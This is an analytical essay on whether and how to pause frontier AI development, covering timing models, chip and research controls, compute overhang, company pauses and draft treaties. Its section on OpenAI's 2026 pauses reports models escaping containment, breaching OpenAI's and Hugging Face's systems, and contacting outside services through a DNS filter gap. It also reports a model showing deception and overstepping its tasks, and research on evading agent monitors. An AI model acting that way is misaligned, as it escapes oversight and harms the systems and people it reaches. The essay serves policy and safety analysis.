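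In a model by the economist Charles Jones (2024), AI speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction, and a planner has to decide how long to keep running it. At 1% a year, for example, the risk would add up to 33% over forty years. The best stopping time depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra wealth falls as people get richer. If it falls quickly, the planner has little reason to risk extinction to make rich people richer. The planner will accept far more risk if AI also extends life.

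### If medicine improves without superintelligence

Bostrom's case for speed weakens if people can live much longer anyway. In the simplified model, with a starting risk of 50% and k at 0.1, the best delay would rise from 9 years to more than 23 if ordinary medicine cut the death rate from 0.025 to 0.005. Expecting such a breakthrough could be enough to weaken the case. Bostrom writes that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for safer AI would carry a lower risk of death for them than waiting ten years at present death rates.

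One commenter complained that Bostrom models safety research in great detail but never estimates how likely a breakthrough on ageing is before superintelligence. The criticism is fair, because the main tables effectively assume that there won't be one. Bostrom replied to another reader that progress on ageing has been slow so far, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. If it does, that would be another reason to pause late.

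### If safety research needs the systems to exist

The argument for hurrying to AGI depends a good deal on the assumed burst of safety progress afterwards. The rates of 70% and 25% are Bostrom's guesses, and nobody can tell from the model whether they are right. If researchers can learn most of what they need from today's systems, a pause now would be nearly as productive as one later, but if AGI works quite differently, early research might be wasted.

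A late pause also has to happen when stopping is hardest. The developer would have a finished system of enormous commercial and military value, and Bostrom himself says any company's lead is only a few months. The system might also do harm before its official launch. Bostrom allows for a more dangerous world in this period by doubling the death rate, which makes the best pause shorter. A shorter pause makes sense if the danger comes from other people's AI and a launch would provide protection, but much less sense if the danger comes from the system awaiting release.

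### Whose risk it is

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, accepts that superintelligence might greatly extend life but calls Bostrom's argument reckless. He objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today and measures their well-being instead of asking what they want. He suspects most people would be baffled by an offer to live to 1,000 in return for even a 1% chance that AI kills everybody in 2030. He also criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

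Häggström calls the paper's limited scope a "deniability clause", because Bostrom can disown the conclusions while policymakers act on them. Bostrom has told critics that he considers the person-affecting standpoint only one part of a more plausible view. He also thinks that people can analyse a choice without deciding who should make it. That is a good defence of the exercise, but the surgery comparison still suggests more than the model can support, because a heart patient chooses for himself and his family survives if the operation fails, while an AI company would be choosing for everyone.

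Another comment compares a 97% chance that everyone dies with a lottery that certainly kills 97% of people and lets the rest live 1,400 years. The simple model treats these as equal, although the lottery's survivors could still have children and carry on human civilisation. Most people would find the lottery monstrous, and anyone who cares at all about humanity's future has a reason to think the first gamble worse. Bostrom answered that deliberately killing people may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to progress is not. That reply addresses who is to blame for the deaths, but not the value of the future that extinction would destroy.

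### How a bad pause does harm

Real pauses are harder to control than the timing model implies, since it assumes that somebody can simply set the launch date. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways they could backfire. A pause that came too early might look pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. Badly designed rules could add paperwork without improving safety. Work might move to less careful countries, secret projects, or military programmes that the rules exempt. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ended, a problem known as compute overhang. A pause strictly enforced by governments might bring intrusive surveillance or turn into a permanent ban. Even an unsuccessful campaign for a pause could discredit the people who gave the warning if no disaster followed.

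These dangers don't all apply to the same pause. A pause that is widely evaded is unlikely to become a fully enforced permanent ban, and strict global enforcement would leave fewer places for secret work. Bostrom gives no probabilities for any of these dangers, and says that campaigns for a pause might also do some good, such as attracting money to safety research.

The earlier worked case gives an idea of how likely failure must be to rule out a pause. Suppose an attempt to wait fails with probability f, and a careless rival then builds the system with only even odds of success. That outcome is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 200 = −50, so trying to wait is worth 60(1 − f) − 50f, or 60 − 110f. Building at once was worth 10, so on these invented numbers, trying to wait is better if the chance of failure is below about 45%.

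## Choosing what to slow: chips, research or use

How likely a pause is to fail depends partly on what it restricts. Governments could limit the manufacture of AI chips, their sale and location, the training runs that use them, research into better algorithms, or the release and use of finished models. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, list 35 measures across these points and grade how ready the technology for each one is. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, and they call their grades preliminary. (Peter Barnett, the first author, is not the Matthew Barnett who co-wrote the inevitability argument.)

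Fifteen of the measures get the top grade, which means they face no technical obstacles. Twelve need significant work, and eight have no working prototype. The table sorts the main measures by grade.

| Where to intervene | No technical hurdle | Significant work needed | No working prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacture | Spotting new factories; shutting factories in a way others can verify | Controlling equipment and materials; inspecting factories | Checking that new chips contain control features |
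| Chip sales and location | Tracking shipments; inspecting data centres | Moving chips into a few registered data centres | Chips that report their own location |
| Training runs | Setting compute limits; controls at the data centre | Setting limits by capability | Controls built into chips or software |
| Algorithmic research | Tracking researchers; instructing AI models not to help | Defining and banning risky research; protecting secrets | AI systems that audit developers |
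| Release and use | Limiting open release; giving access only to selected users | Protecting model weights; chips that can run models but not train them | Models that resist retraining; limits on home computers |

The grades leave out politics. For example, tracking where leading researchers go and whom they work for gets the top grade, even though governments would have to monitor people who have broken no law.

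### Chips

A moratorium on making AI chips would leave existing chips running but stop the total from growing. Peter Barnett and colleagues think it could delay dangerous AI by decades, perhaps even without controls on existing chips or research. The most advanced chips come from only dozens of factories, which are so large, expensive and fragile that rival states could confirm a shutdown from satellite images and electricity use.

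Such a moratorium would have to start early. AI compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to a November 2026 finding in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At that rate, the world would have almost seven times as much compute after a two-year delay.

A moratorium would affect more than AI. Advanced factories also make processors for phones and laptops, so governments would have to accept shortages of these or put inspectors inside to check what each factory produced. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, and the owners of half-built ones would have no chips to put in them. A moratorium would also preserve countries' current ranking in computing capacity, which would give China a strong reason to refuse. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of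 the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Limits on sales keep chips away from particular buyers, and tracking lets officials find chips and inspect them or switch them off. Neither reduces the total number of chips without limits on production. Plan A, a US–China slowdown proposed in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, depends heavily on knowing where the chips are. In a summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of AI compute sits in large data centres that countries could declare. Checking equipment would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of a new centre, or $38–380 million for one costing $38 billion.

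If total compute grew a hundredfold and the other 1% kept its share, that 1% would equal all the AI compute in existence today. Sales limits also encourage the excluded country to build its own industry. China has more reason than most to do so, since Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the country is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

### Training runs

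A limit on the compute in a single training run, of the kind the Future of Life Institute suggested in 2023, would stop developers from training the largest models without affecting most research and products. Officials could enforce it at the data centre by slowing the links between chips. Training a frontier model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, so slower links make training impractical but still let the chips answer users' questions. Officials could also use outside measurements, such as power use, to judge what kind of work the chips are doing.

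The main drawback of limiting training is losing the benefits that larger models would have brought. Peter Barnett and colleagues accept that some benefits would come later, but think people could keep many of the advantages of AI built for narrow purposes. They also point out that if a dangerous model already exists, a training limit comes too late and authorities have to control how people run the model. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes hard caps on both training and operation, so that AI becomes neither too powerful nor too fast. He would write the caps into law and build them into chips, but the chip features needed for this don't exist yet.

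### Research and algorithms

Several proposals add limits on research, because better algorithms can make up for a shortage of chips. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for example, combines limits on the scale of training with restrictions on certain research.

Some algorithms would leak even under strict secrecy. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 transparency plan* estimates that if all research were public, secret projects could use about 67% of algorithmic progress (the rest includes large datasets that are hard to copy). It estimates that about 47% would leak if researchers worked inside a secured site and published only censored reports, and about 14% even if they could neither leave the site nor send messages out. These are rough guesses by people who say they are not security experts. Based on them, the project prefers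 that nobody discovers dangerous algorithms at all.

Restricting research could also make it harder for outsiders to judge the danger. One commenter on *AI 2040* wanted penalties for spreading advances in machine learning and cited American secrecy about military radar as a precedent. Someone from the project replied that such rules would probably damage public discussion of AI's risks and of companies' safety claims.

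A ban on "dangerous research" is also hard to write, and officials would struggle to recognise what they had banned, because one change to a model can make it more pleasant to use, safer and more capable at the same time. Another commenter imagined an Indian company publishing a paper about data that makes its AI more pleasant to use. Some academics suspect that the data also makes the model smarter, but the standard tests don't show it. By the time American officials have raised the matter with India, rivals have copied the method. The commenter doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than half, though that figure is a guess, and was far more confident that governments could control chips and factories.

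### Release and use

Limits on release keep a model's weights from spreading, and limits on use control what people do with a model that already exists. Much of the work of enforcing these limits needs no new technology, because companies already run their best models on their own servers and can refuse customers.

The *AI 2040 transparency plan* would set stricter rules for more dangerous tasks. Ordinary work such as law or medicine could remain private if it used models behind the frontier. Companies would have to keep records when customers used AI to build robots or chips, or for research relevant to engineered pandemics. AI that helps to develop other AI would run only in closely monitored research centres. This would preserve most of AI's everyday benefits but reduce privacy somewhat, and independent researchers could study a model only as far as the rules allowed.

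Limiting releases by the leading companies alone would not work for long. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics chip trailed the frontier by a year or less. Once a dangerous model runs on home computers, controlling its use would require monitoring those computers, and Peter Barnett and colleagues place such monitoring among the least developed measures.

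### How a compute cap weakens

A cap on training compute limits capability only indirectly. Suppose a government sets the cap at 100 units because it thinks a model trained with more would be dangerous. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, developers can reach the dangerous level with 33 units after one year and 11 after two. To hold capability still, the government has to lower the cap tenfold every

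log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1 years

Other well-known estimates are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three sources, in which the compute needed halves every six to eight months, or falls by between just under threefold and fourfold a year. But in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, Anson Ho guesses a much higher rate of about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that it lies between twofold and fiftyfold. Unlike many earlier estimates, his includes the later training that produces models able to reason at length.

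| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | Time until the cap must be ten times lower | Growth in effective compute under a fixed cap after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of Ho's range | 3.3 years | 8-fold |
| 3-fold | Older estimates | 2.1 years | 27-fold |
| 10-fold | Ho's best guess | 1 year | 1,000-fold |
| 50-fold | High end of Ho's range | 7 months | 125,000-fold |

Ho's best guess is that a regulator would have to cut the cap by 90% every year. A limit that at first affected only a few companies would soon apply to start-ups and universities, and the regulator would have to inspect more places as the cap fell.

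The right rate also depends on whether the dangerous model already exists. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly developers cut the compute needed to match existing capabilities. One way to catch up is distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. Distillation can't take a developer beyond the best model available to learn from. A cap imposed before anyone has trained the dangerous model should therefore weaken more slowly than one imposed afterwards.

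Some of the measured progress may also stop if compute stops growing. Ho describes experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a run of 10^15 arithmetic operations, and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. As training runs grew, this one invention therefore looked like a series of new ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that the apparent improvement would have been much smaller without the growth in compute.

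*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. In the model, halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of task length, so a doubling that now takes six months would take a year. But the model assumes that software can't advance rapidly on its own, which is part of what a pause would need to prevent. Epoch AI also warns that researchers ran the transformer experiments on very small models and extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. Ho notes that AI improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

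The claim that a chip moratorium could delay transformative AI by decades is plausible only if algorithms improve far more slowly once the supply of chips stops growing. If they kept improving threefold a year, ten years of progress would be worth about 59,000 times as much compute. There is less reason to expect such a slowdown under a cap on the size of individual training runs, because developers could use their other chips for experiments and for producing better data.

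### Compute overhang

A pause that restricts algorithms but lets companies keep adding chips would create a large compute overhang, which anyone who broke the pause could use at once. Tom Davidson makes this criticism of Plan A in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. He fears an intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that improves AI, so that rapid progress feeds on itself. To prevent one, Plan A would hold back software from about 2030 while compute kept growing.

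Davidson takes his figures from the AI Futures Project itself. Compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, or 10,000-fold in all. Each tenfold rise would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the explosion would have taken a year in 2030, it would take:

- **In 2033, after two tenfold rises:** 365 days / 5² = 14.6 days, or about two weeks.
- **In 2040, after four tenfold rises:** 365 days / 5⁴ = 0.58 days, or about 14 hours.

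A hundredfold rise in three years means nearly fivefold growth a year, much faster than the 2.6-fold that Epoch AI found. At Epoch's rate, compute would grow only 18-fold in three years, and the explosion would take about seven weeks. But Epoch also found that the capacity to run AI agents, which depends on memory and the links between chips as well as raw speed, grew 4.6-fold in a year. At that rate it would grow 97-fold in three years, almost the same as Davidson's figure. Since agents would be doing the research, this growth rate may be more relevant.

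The estimate of 14 hours is harder to believe. A commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that some research steps take time however many chips are available. An experiment that needs a week to give a result won't finish sooner with more compute. If such waits made up a tenth of the original year, the explosion would last at least five weeks with any amount of compute. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report, listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, that the difficulty of dividing up work and recombining it could hold back even millions of virtual researchers. Still, five weeks would give other governments far less time to react than a year.

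Unused algorithms can build up as well. Under Plan A, companies publish their discoveries and an international body decides which are too dangerous to use, so anyone who cheated could adopt all the banned ones at once. More companies and countries would also acquire enough chips to attempt an intelligence explosion. Each would have reason to fear that another might start first, and this fear could break the pause.

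Davidson thinks the importance of all this depends on what would have happened without a deal. If an intelligence explosion were coming anyway and had a 99% chance of killing everyone, making it faster could hardly make matters worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10%, building up chips could create a new danger.

### Growing chips or improving software

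An alternative is to stop adding chips and let software improve slowly. Both approaches control how fast AI improves, but they produce different kinds of systems.

Davidson accepts that AI progress that comes from more hardware probably produces safer models. With plenty of compute, a company can run a very large model that writes out its reasoning in ordinary language, which people can read and check. A company short of chips has more reason to develop compact models that reason in "neuralese", strings of internal numbers that people can't read. New chips also can't leak to a secret project the way a new algorithm can. And more compute lets existing AI do more useful work during the pause, including safety research.

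Growth through software avoids the overhang, so a broken agreement would lead to a slower and less dangerous race. It also leaves fewer projects with enough chips to cheat. Davidson suggests that developers could reduce leaks by improving security and favouring algorithms that work well only at large scale or on the special chips in approved data centres. He adds that researchers will eventually have to learn to make neuralese systems safe, and that models whose reasoning is still readable could help them do so.

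He isn't sure which approach is safer, but argues for starting with software because that choice is easier to reverse. If researchers found they couldn't trust neuralese models, governments could allow more data centres, though building them would take time. If governments started with hardware and then found they couldn't detect cheating quickly enough, the direct cost of reversing course would be much higher, because they would have to destroy data centres and chip factories worth huge sums.

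This argument is strong for chips but weaker for knowledge. One participant in the *AI 2040* discussion expected most AI chips to fail after about five years of use, but a government can't make researchers forget an algorithm. Starting with software keeps the choice open only if dangerous discoveries stay secret or need more chips than a cheater could hide. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that a good share of these discoveries would leak.

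The project's main answer to the overhang is deterrence. Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* explains that the plan relies on each side being able to destroy the other's data centres if it cheats. Davidson doubts that governments would carry out the threat. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* counts Davidson's criticism among the constructive ones, and the project has not ruled out his alternative. A contributor to *AI 2040* proposed a version that restricts the supply of chips and lets algorithms improve, and thought this alone could often gain 15 to 30 years. A reply in the AI Futures Project discussion ranked it among about five plans that could compete with the published one.

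The project gave two reasons for caution about a proposal to dismantle the entire chip supply chain. First, if AI made little progress during the agreement and did little useful work, the extra time would be worth much less. Second, a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter more. Under Plan A it would be tiny compared with the approved projects, but in a world without advanced chips it might spend years improving its algorithms until it could automate AI research. The second objection is weaker against a freeze that leaves today's chips in use, because a secret project would still be small compared with the declared ones.

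## Pausing in one company or one country

Worldwide limits on chips or research would need many governments to act together, and none is in force. The pauses in frontier AI so far have been decisions by a single company. OpenAI stopped parts of its work several times between July and October 2026, after its models broke out of the systems meant to contain them.

### The August pause

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards lowered to show the models' full ability. The models got around the controls isolating them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. OpenAI responded by halting the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code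 or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one.

A test result gave OpenAI a second reason to slow down. On August 7 it concluded that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at this level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

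On August 18, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for good answers and actions. Smaller-scale training had continued. The two weeks were already over, but the largest planned reinforcement learning run and many jobs involving Astra were still on hold.

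OpenAI used the time to isolate risky jobs from the internet and extend its monitoring. Automatic detectors now check a model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to stop the job unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

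On September 1 OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. Two days later, and 16 days after announcing the pause, it released the model with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

### The September pause

On September 20 OpenAI was training an internal research model to answer questions using an offline copy of the web. The model found a gap in the filter on the domain name system, which translates website names into network addresses, and used the gap to contact a public chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

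OpenAI first stopped only that run, and later extended the pause to all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and to running them with tools. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safety case (an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to run) had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet".

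OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from September 20 to October 1, but the company announced the wider stop only on September 25, so the widest phase may have lasted as little as six days. OpenAI did not resume training the model that escaped, and planned a new run with more work on alignment (making a model behave as intended).

Frontier training now takes place without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the barriers for weaknesses. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It would have helped in September only if someone had given the order promptly. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

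OpenAI announced the restart on October 23, three weeks after it happened, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The day before the announcement, the evaluation group METR (October 2026) published "Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems", which describes several ways for an AI agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring. The paper shows that outside testers could find gaps in safeguards the company was relying on. METR examined the system as it stood in July, so the findings can't show whether the October restart was premature.

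OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters (September 2026), in "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports", said the model had fallen short in alignment tests, with problems that reportedly included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so customers waited perhaps a month or two longer for a new model.

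| What OpenAI stopped | Length | Condition for going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models running code or using internet-connected tools in research clusters, from July | Varied by job | A secure way to run each job |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, by August | Two weeks | Stronger barriers and wider monitoring |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on August 18 | Smaller trials and more evidence of alignment |
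| Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models, in September | Until October 1 | Confirmation that the gap was closed, and further simulated attacks |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved | The company's alignment standards, which it did not meet |

### Pausing after a failed test

Companies can agree in advance which test results should trigger a pause. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that developers test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research and notifies the other developers, who pause related work as well. Researchers then study the capability and add protections, and work resumes once the model meets stated safety thresholds. The scheme could rely on public pressure, a contract between developers, a shared auditor, or law.

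OpenAI's response to the Astra tests resembled the first half of this scheme, but its main rival, Anthropic, did not also stop. In June Anthropic had called for a global pause in AI development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). But in August it said its most capable models would not need a pause if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, as Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). These positions are compatible, because a company can want everyone to stop but see little point in stopping alone.

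Alaga and Schuett warned that an agreement between competitors to pause might break antitrust law, which generally forbids rivals from jointly restricting what they produce. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed a call by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, to slow development, and TechSpot reports that this helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

Testing can also be dangerous. The Hugging Face breach happened during a test, so OpenAI had to secure its research systems before it could safely learn more about Astra. But a company that suspends evaluations along with training may lose the evidence it needs to end the pause. OpenAI partly addressed this problem in August by moving its safety and alignment research to the new secure systems first.

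### What companies have promised

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards against a Critical capability while a model is still in development, even if the company does not plan to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, but OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice. These leaders have the power to stop development and are also responsible for the company's commercial success. A committee of the board oversees their decisions.

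OpenAI weakened the promise in a 2025 revision. Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* reports that the company may now adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections. OpenAI said it would make any such change cautiously.

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 the company replaced this commitment with a weaker one, partly because it saw little benefit in stopping while competitors carried on. Under the new policy, it would consider a delay if it were leading AI development and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

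There is a reasonable case for both changes. If careful companies have to stop whenever they find a danger and careless ones don't, the careless ones may build the most powerful systems. But an exception for competition makes the promise to pause least reliable when competition is strongest. A rival also can't count on a pause that its own next release might cancel.

Since the summer, OpenAI has been moving towards stricter requirements again. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is rewriting its safety framework, most of which dates from 2023, because its models have begun to reach the most dangerous levels the framework describes. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI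 calls full safety cases an aspiration because nobody can yet make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aircraft or nuclear plants.

### Bills in Washington and London

A law could remove the exception for competition, at least among companies in the same country. Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development, outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI..." (Reason magazine, November 2026) objects that the prohibition would cover existing systems. If that is right, the bill would reverse some of what companies have already built as well as stop them from going further.

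The bill will lapse when a new Congress convenes in January unless the current one passes it first. Casar has named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Either measure would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. After meeting China's president in September, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models*).

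Some members of Congress have pursued a more limited measure. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, describes efforts in August to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill after Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed security incidents involving their models. An emergency shutdown would allow development to continue at other times, but any pause needs a reliable way to stop a running system, and OpenAI's mechanism for doing this failed in September.

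In Britain, Alex Sobel's bill to prohibit the development of superintelligence would probably need the government to make time for it, because bills from individual members rarely become law otherwise. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, according to "Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation" (Business Quarter, December 2026). A British ban would directly affect Google DeepMind, which is based in London, but its American parent company could move the prohibited work abroad.

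### Votes against data centres

Local voters have had more success in stopping construction. On November 3, 2026, they sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 ballot measures to restrict building across ten American states, according to "Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure" (Political Wire, November 2026). "Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects" (Capital B, November 2026) names Harwood, North Dakota, as the industry's only victory.

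These votes don't restrict what companies do with the chips they already have, and a developer refused by one town can try another. The votes could still slow the growth of compute if enough places refuse data centres, since each new search for land and power takes time. But opponents mostly cite electricity and water bills, water use and air pollution. Many might accept a data centre that paid its own costs and was built far from their homes, so the results are weak evidence of support for a pause in AI research.

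### Whether others would overtake

The main objection to pausing alone is that competitors would keep working. They could win the paused company's customers, recruit its researchers, and eventually build the most powerful systems. The paused company would then have less influence over how people build and use those systems. Trump applies this argument to countries when he says the United States must keep its lead over China.

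The objection is right that pausing alone hurts the party that stops. But the pause makes the world less safe only if whoever takes the lead is less careful, or if the race intensifies. If an equally careful rival moves ahead, the harm falls mainly on the paused company's shareholders.

One reply is that followers depend on the leaders. They train smaller models on the answers of better ones, adopt published methods and avoid ideas that the leaders have shown to be dead ends. If the leader pauses, followers can catch up with its existing models, but after that they have to find improvements themselves. Estimates of how long the leader would stay ahead therefore depend heavily on how much of the followers' speed comes from copying.

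This reply is stronger for a country than for a company. When OpenAI stopped in September, followers could still learn from Anthropic and Google, which didn't need OpenAI's help to keep advancing. An American law that stopped all three would leave Chinese developers with much less to copy. The law would work less well if a paused company kept releasing models it had already trained, because each release would give followers more to learn from.

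Supporters of a pause also argue that a short one sets a company back only a little. OpenAI's August and September pauses lasted about 25 days in total. Sebastian Raschka estimated a three-month lead over downloadable models, and losing all 25 days would have used up only a little over a quarter of it. The actual loss was probably smaller because other work continued. But OpenAI has no such lead over Anthropic, and Axios noted that the August pause could put the two companies on different release schedules as both prepared to go public.

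Safeguards added during a pause can set a company back more than the pause itself. A two-week pause takes up about 4% of a year, whereas OpenAI's monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers for as long as it is used. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company that adopts such standards alone will fall a little further behind its rivals each month, even after training resumes.

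### From two weeks to several years

OpenAI's pauses show that a leading company can stop work despite competition. It halted valuable work at short notice, though no law required it to and a close competitor continued. The pauses caused no obvious lasting setback, since OpenAI released Astra soon after the first and GPT-6.2 Astra soon after the second. This is some evidence that other companies could also pause without a lasting setback.

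These pauses are much weaker evidence about a pause lasting years. OpenAI stopped mainly to deal with particular security failures, and its engineers had a good idea of how to fix them. Nobody knows how long it would take to make far more capable models reliably safe, so a company that waited for that could not tell its investors or staff when work would resume. The pauses were also too brief to show whether researchers would leave or rivals would take the lead.

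The reinforcement learning run that OpenAI put on hold in August is closer to a long pause, because restarting it depended on evidence of alignment as well as better security. OpenAI lacked such evidence for GPT-6.1 Astra, which had failed its tests, so it instead gave up on the model and released a different one. That was a real sacrifice, but it did not stop the development of more capable models.

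OpenAI also chose the conditions for restarting and decided for itself when it had met them. Outsiders learned of the two-week August pause after it had ended, and of the October restart three weeks after it happened. A competitor willing to pause only while OpenAI paused would not have known when to stop or when to resume.

OpenAI told the Associated Press that it expects to "hit pause" again as AI develops. But for the longer term, it is asking the leading laboratories to act together on the pace of development, and governments to change their incentives, help with monitoring and encourage cooperation between countries.

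## Agreeing a pause between states

Researchers have drafted several agreements under which governments would hold back AI together, but no government has adopted one. Most begin with the United States and China, because companies there do most of the frontier work. Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI estimated in 2025 that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They thought a pause by both countries might last a couple of years before a developer elsewhere caught up, so they want the two powers to persuade all other countries to join.

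### A draft treaty to stop before AGI

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council governing a worldwide coalition. The council could admit other powerful states but would stay small so it could change the rules quickly.

The coalition would forbid training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations in total. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 operations to train its R1 model, so the upper limit would restrict new models to about a quarter of R1's training compute. People could keep using existing models.

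Anyone who owned more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. A rough calculation shows why the limit is so small. If each chip does about 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them do 1.6 × 10^16, and would reach the two thresholds in

10^22 / (1.6 × 10^16) = 625,000 seconds, or about a week

10^24 / (1.6 × 10^16) = 62.5 million seconds, or about two years

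The owner of a small unmonitored cluster could easily exceed the lower threshold in secret but would need about two years to reach the upper one.

Scher and colleagues would also forbid research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to monitor. They dislike restricting research but propose it because a compute limit weakens as algorithms improve. Sudden improvements worry them more than steady ones, since inspectors might have no warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. The draft makes exceptions for AI with a specific use, such as self-driving cars.

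The coalition would start by restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that refused to join. If someone still tried to build superintelligence, members would move from diplomacy to sanctions and then to whatever other means they had of disrupting the project, and the draft doesn't rule out force.

The halt could last for decades, until member states judged that AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially. But they don't know how long the safety problems will take to solve, so they prefer to prepare for a long halt that leaders could end early.

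The argument for stopping soon is that nobody knows which model will be the first dangerous one. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher compares continuing development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog. The draft agreement deals mainly with training, so it would do little about a dangerous model that already exists. Since Astra has already reached OpenAI's Critical level of hacking ability, a government adopting the draft today would probably need to add controls on the use of existing models.

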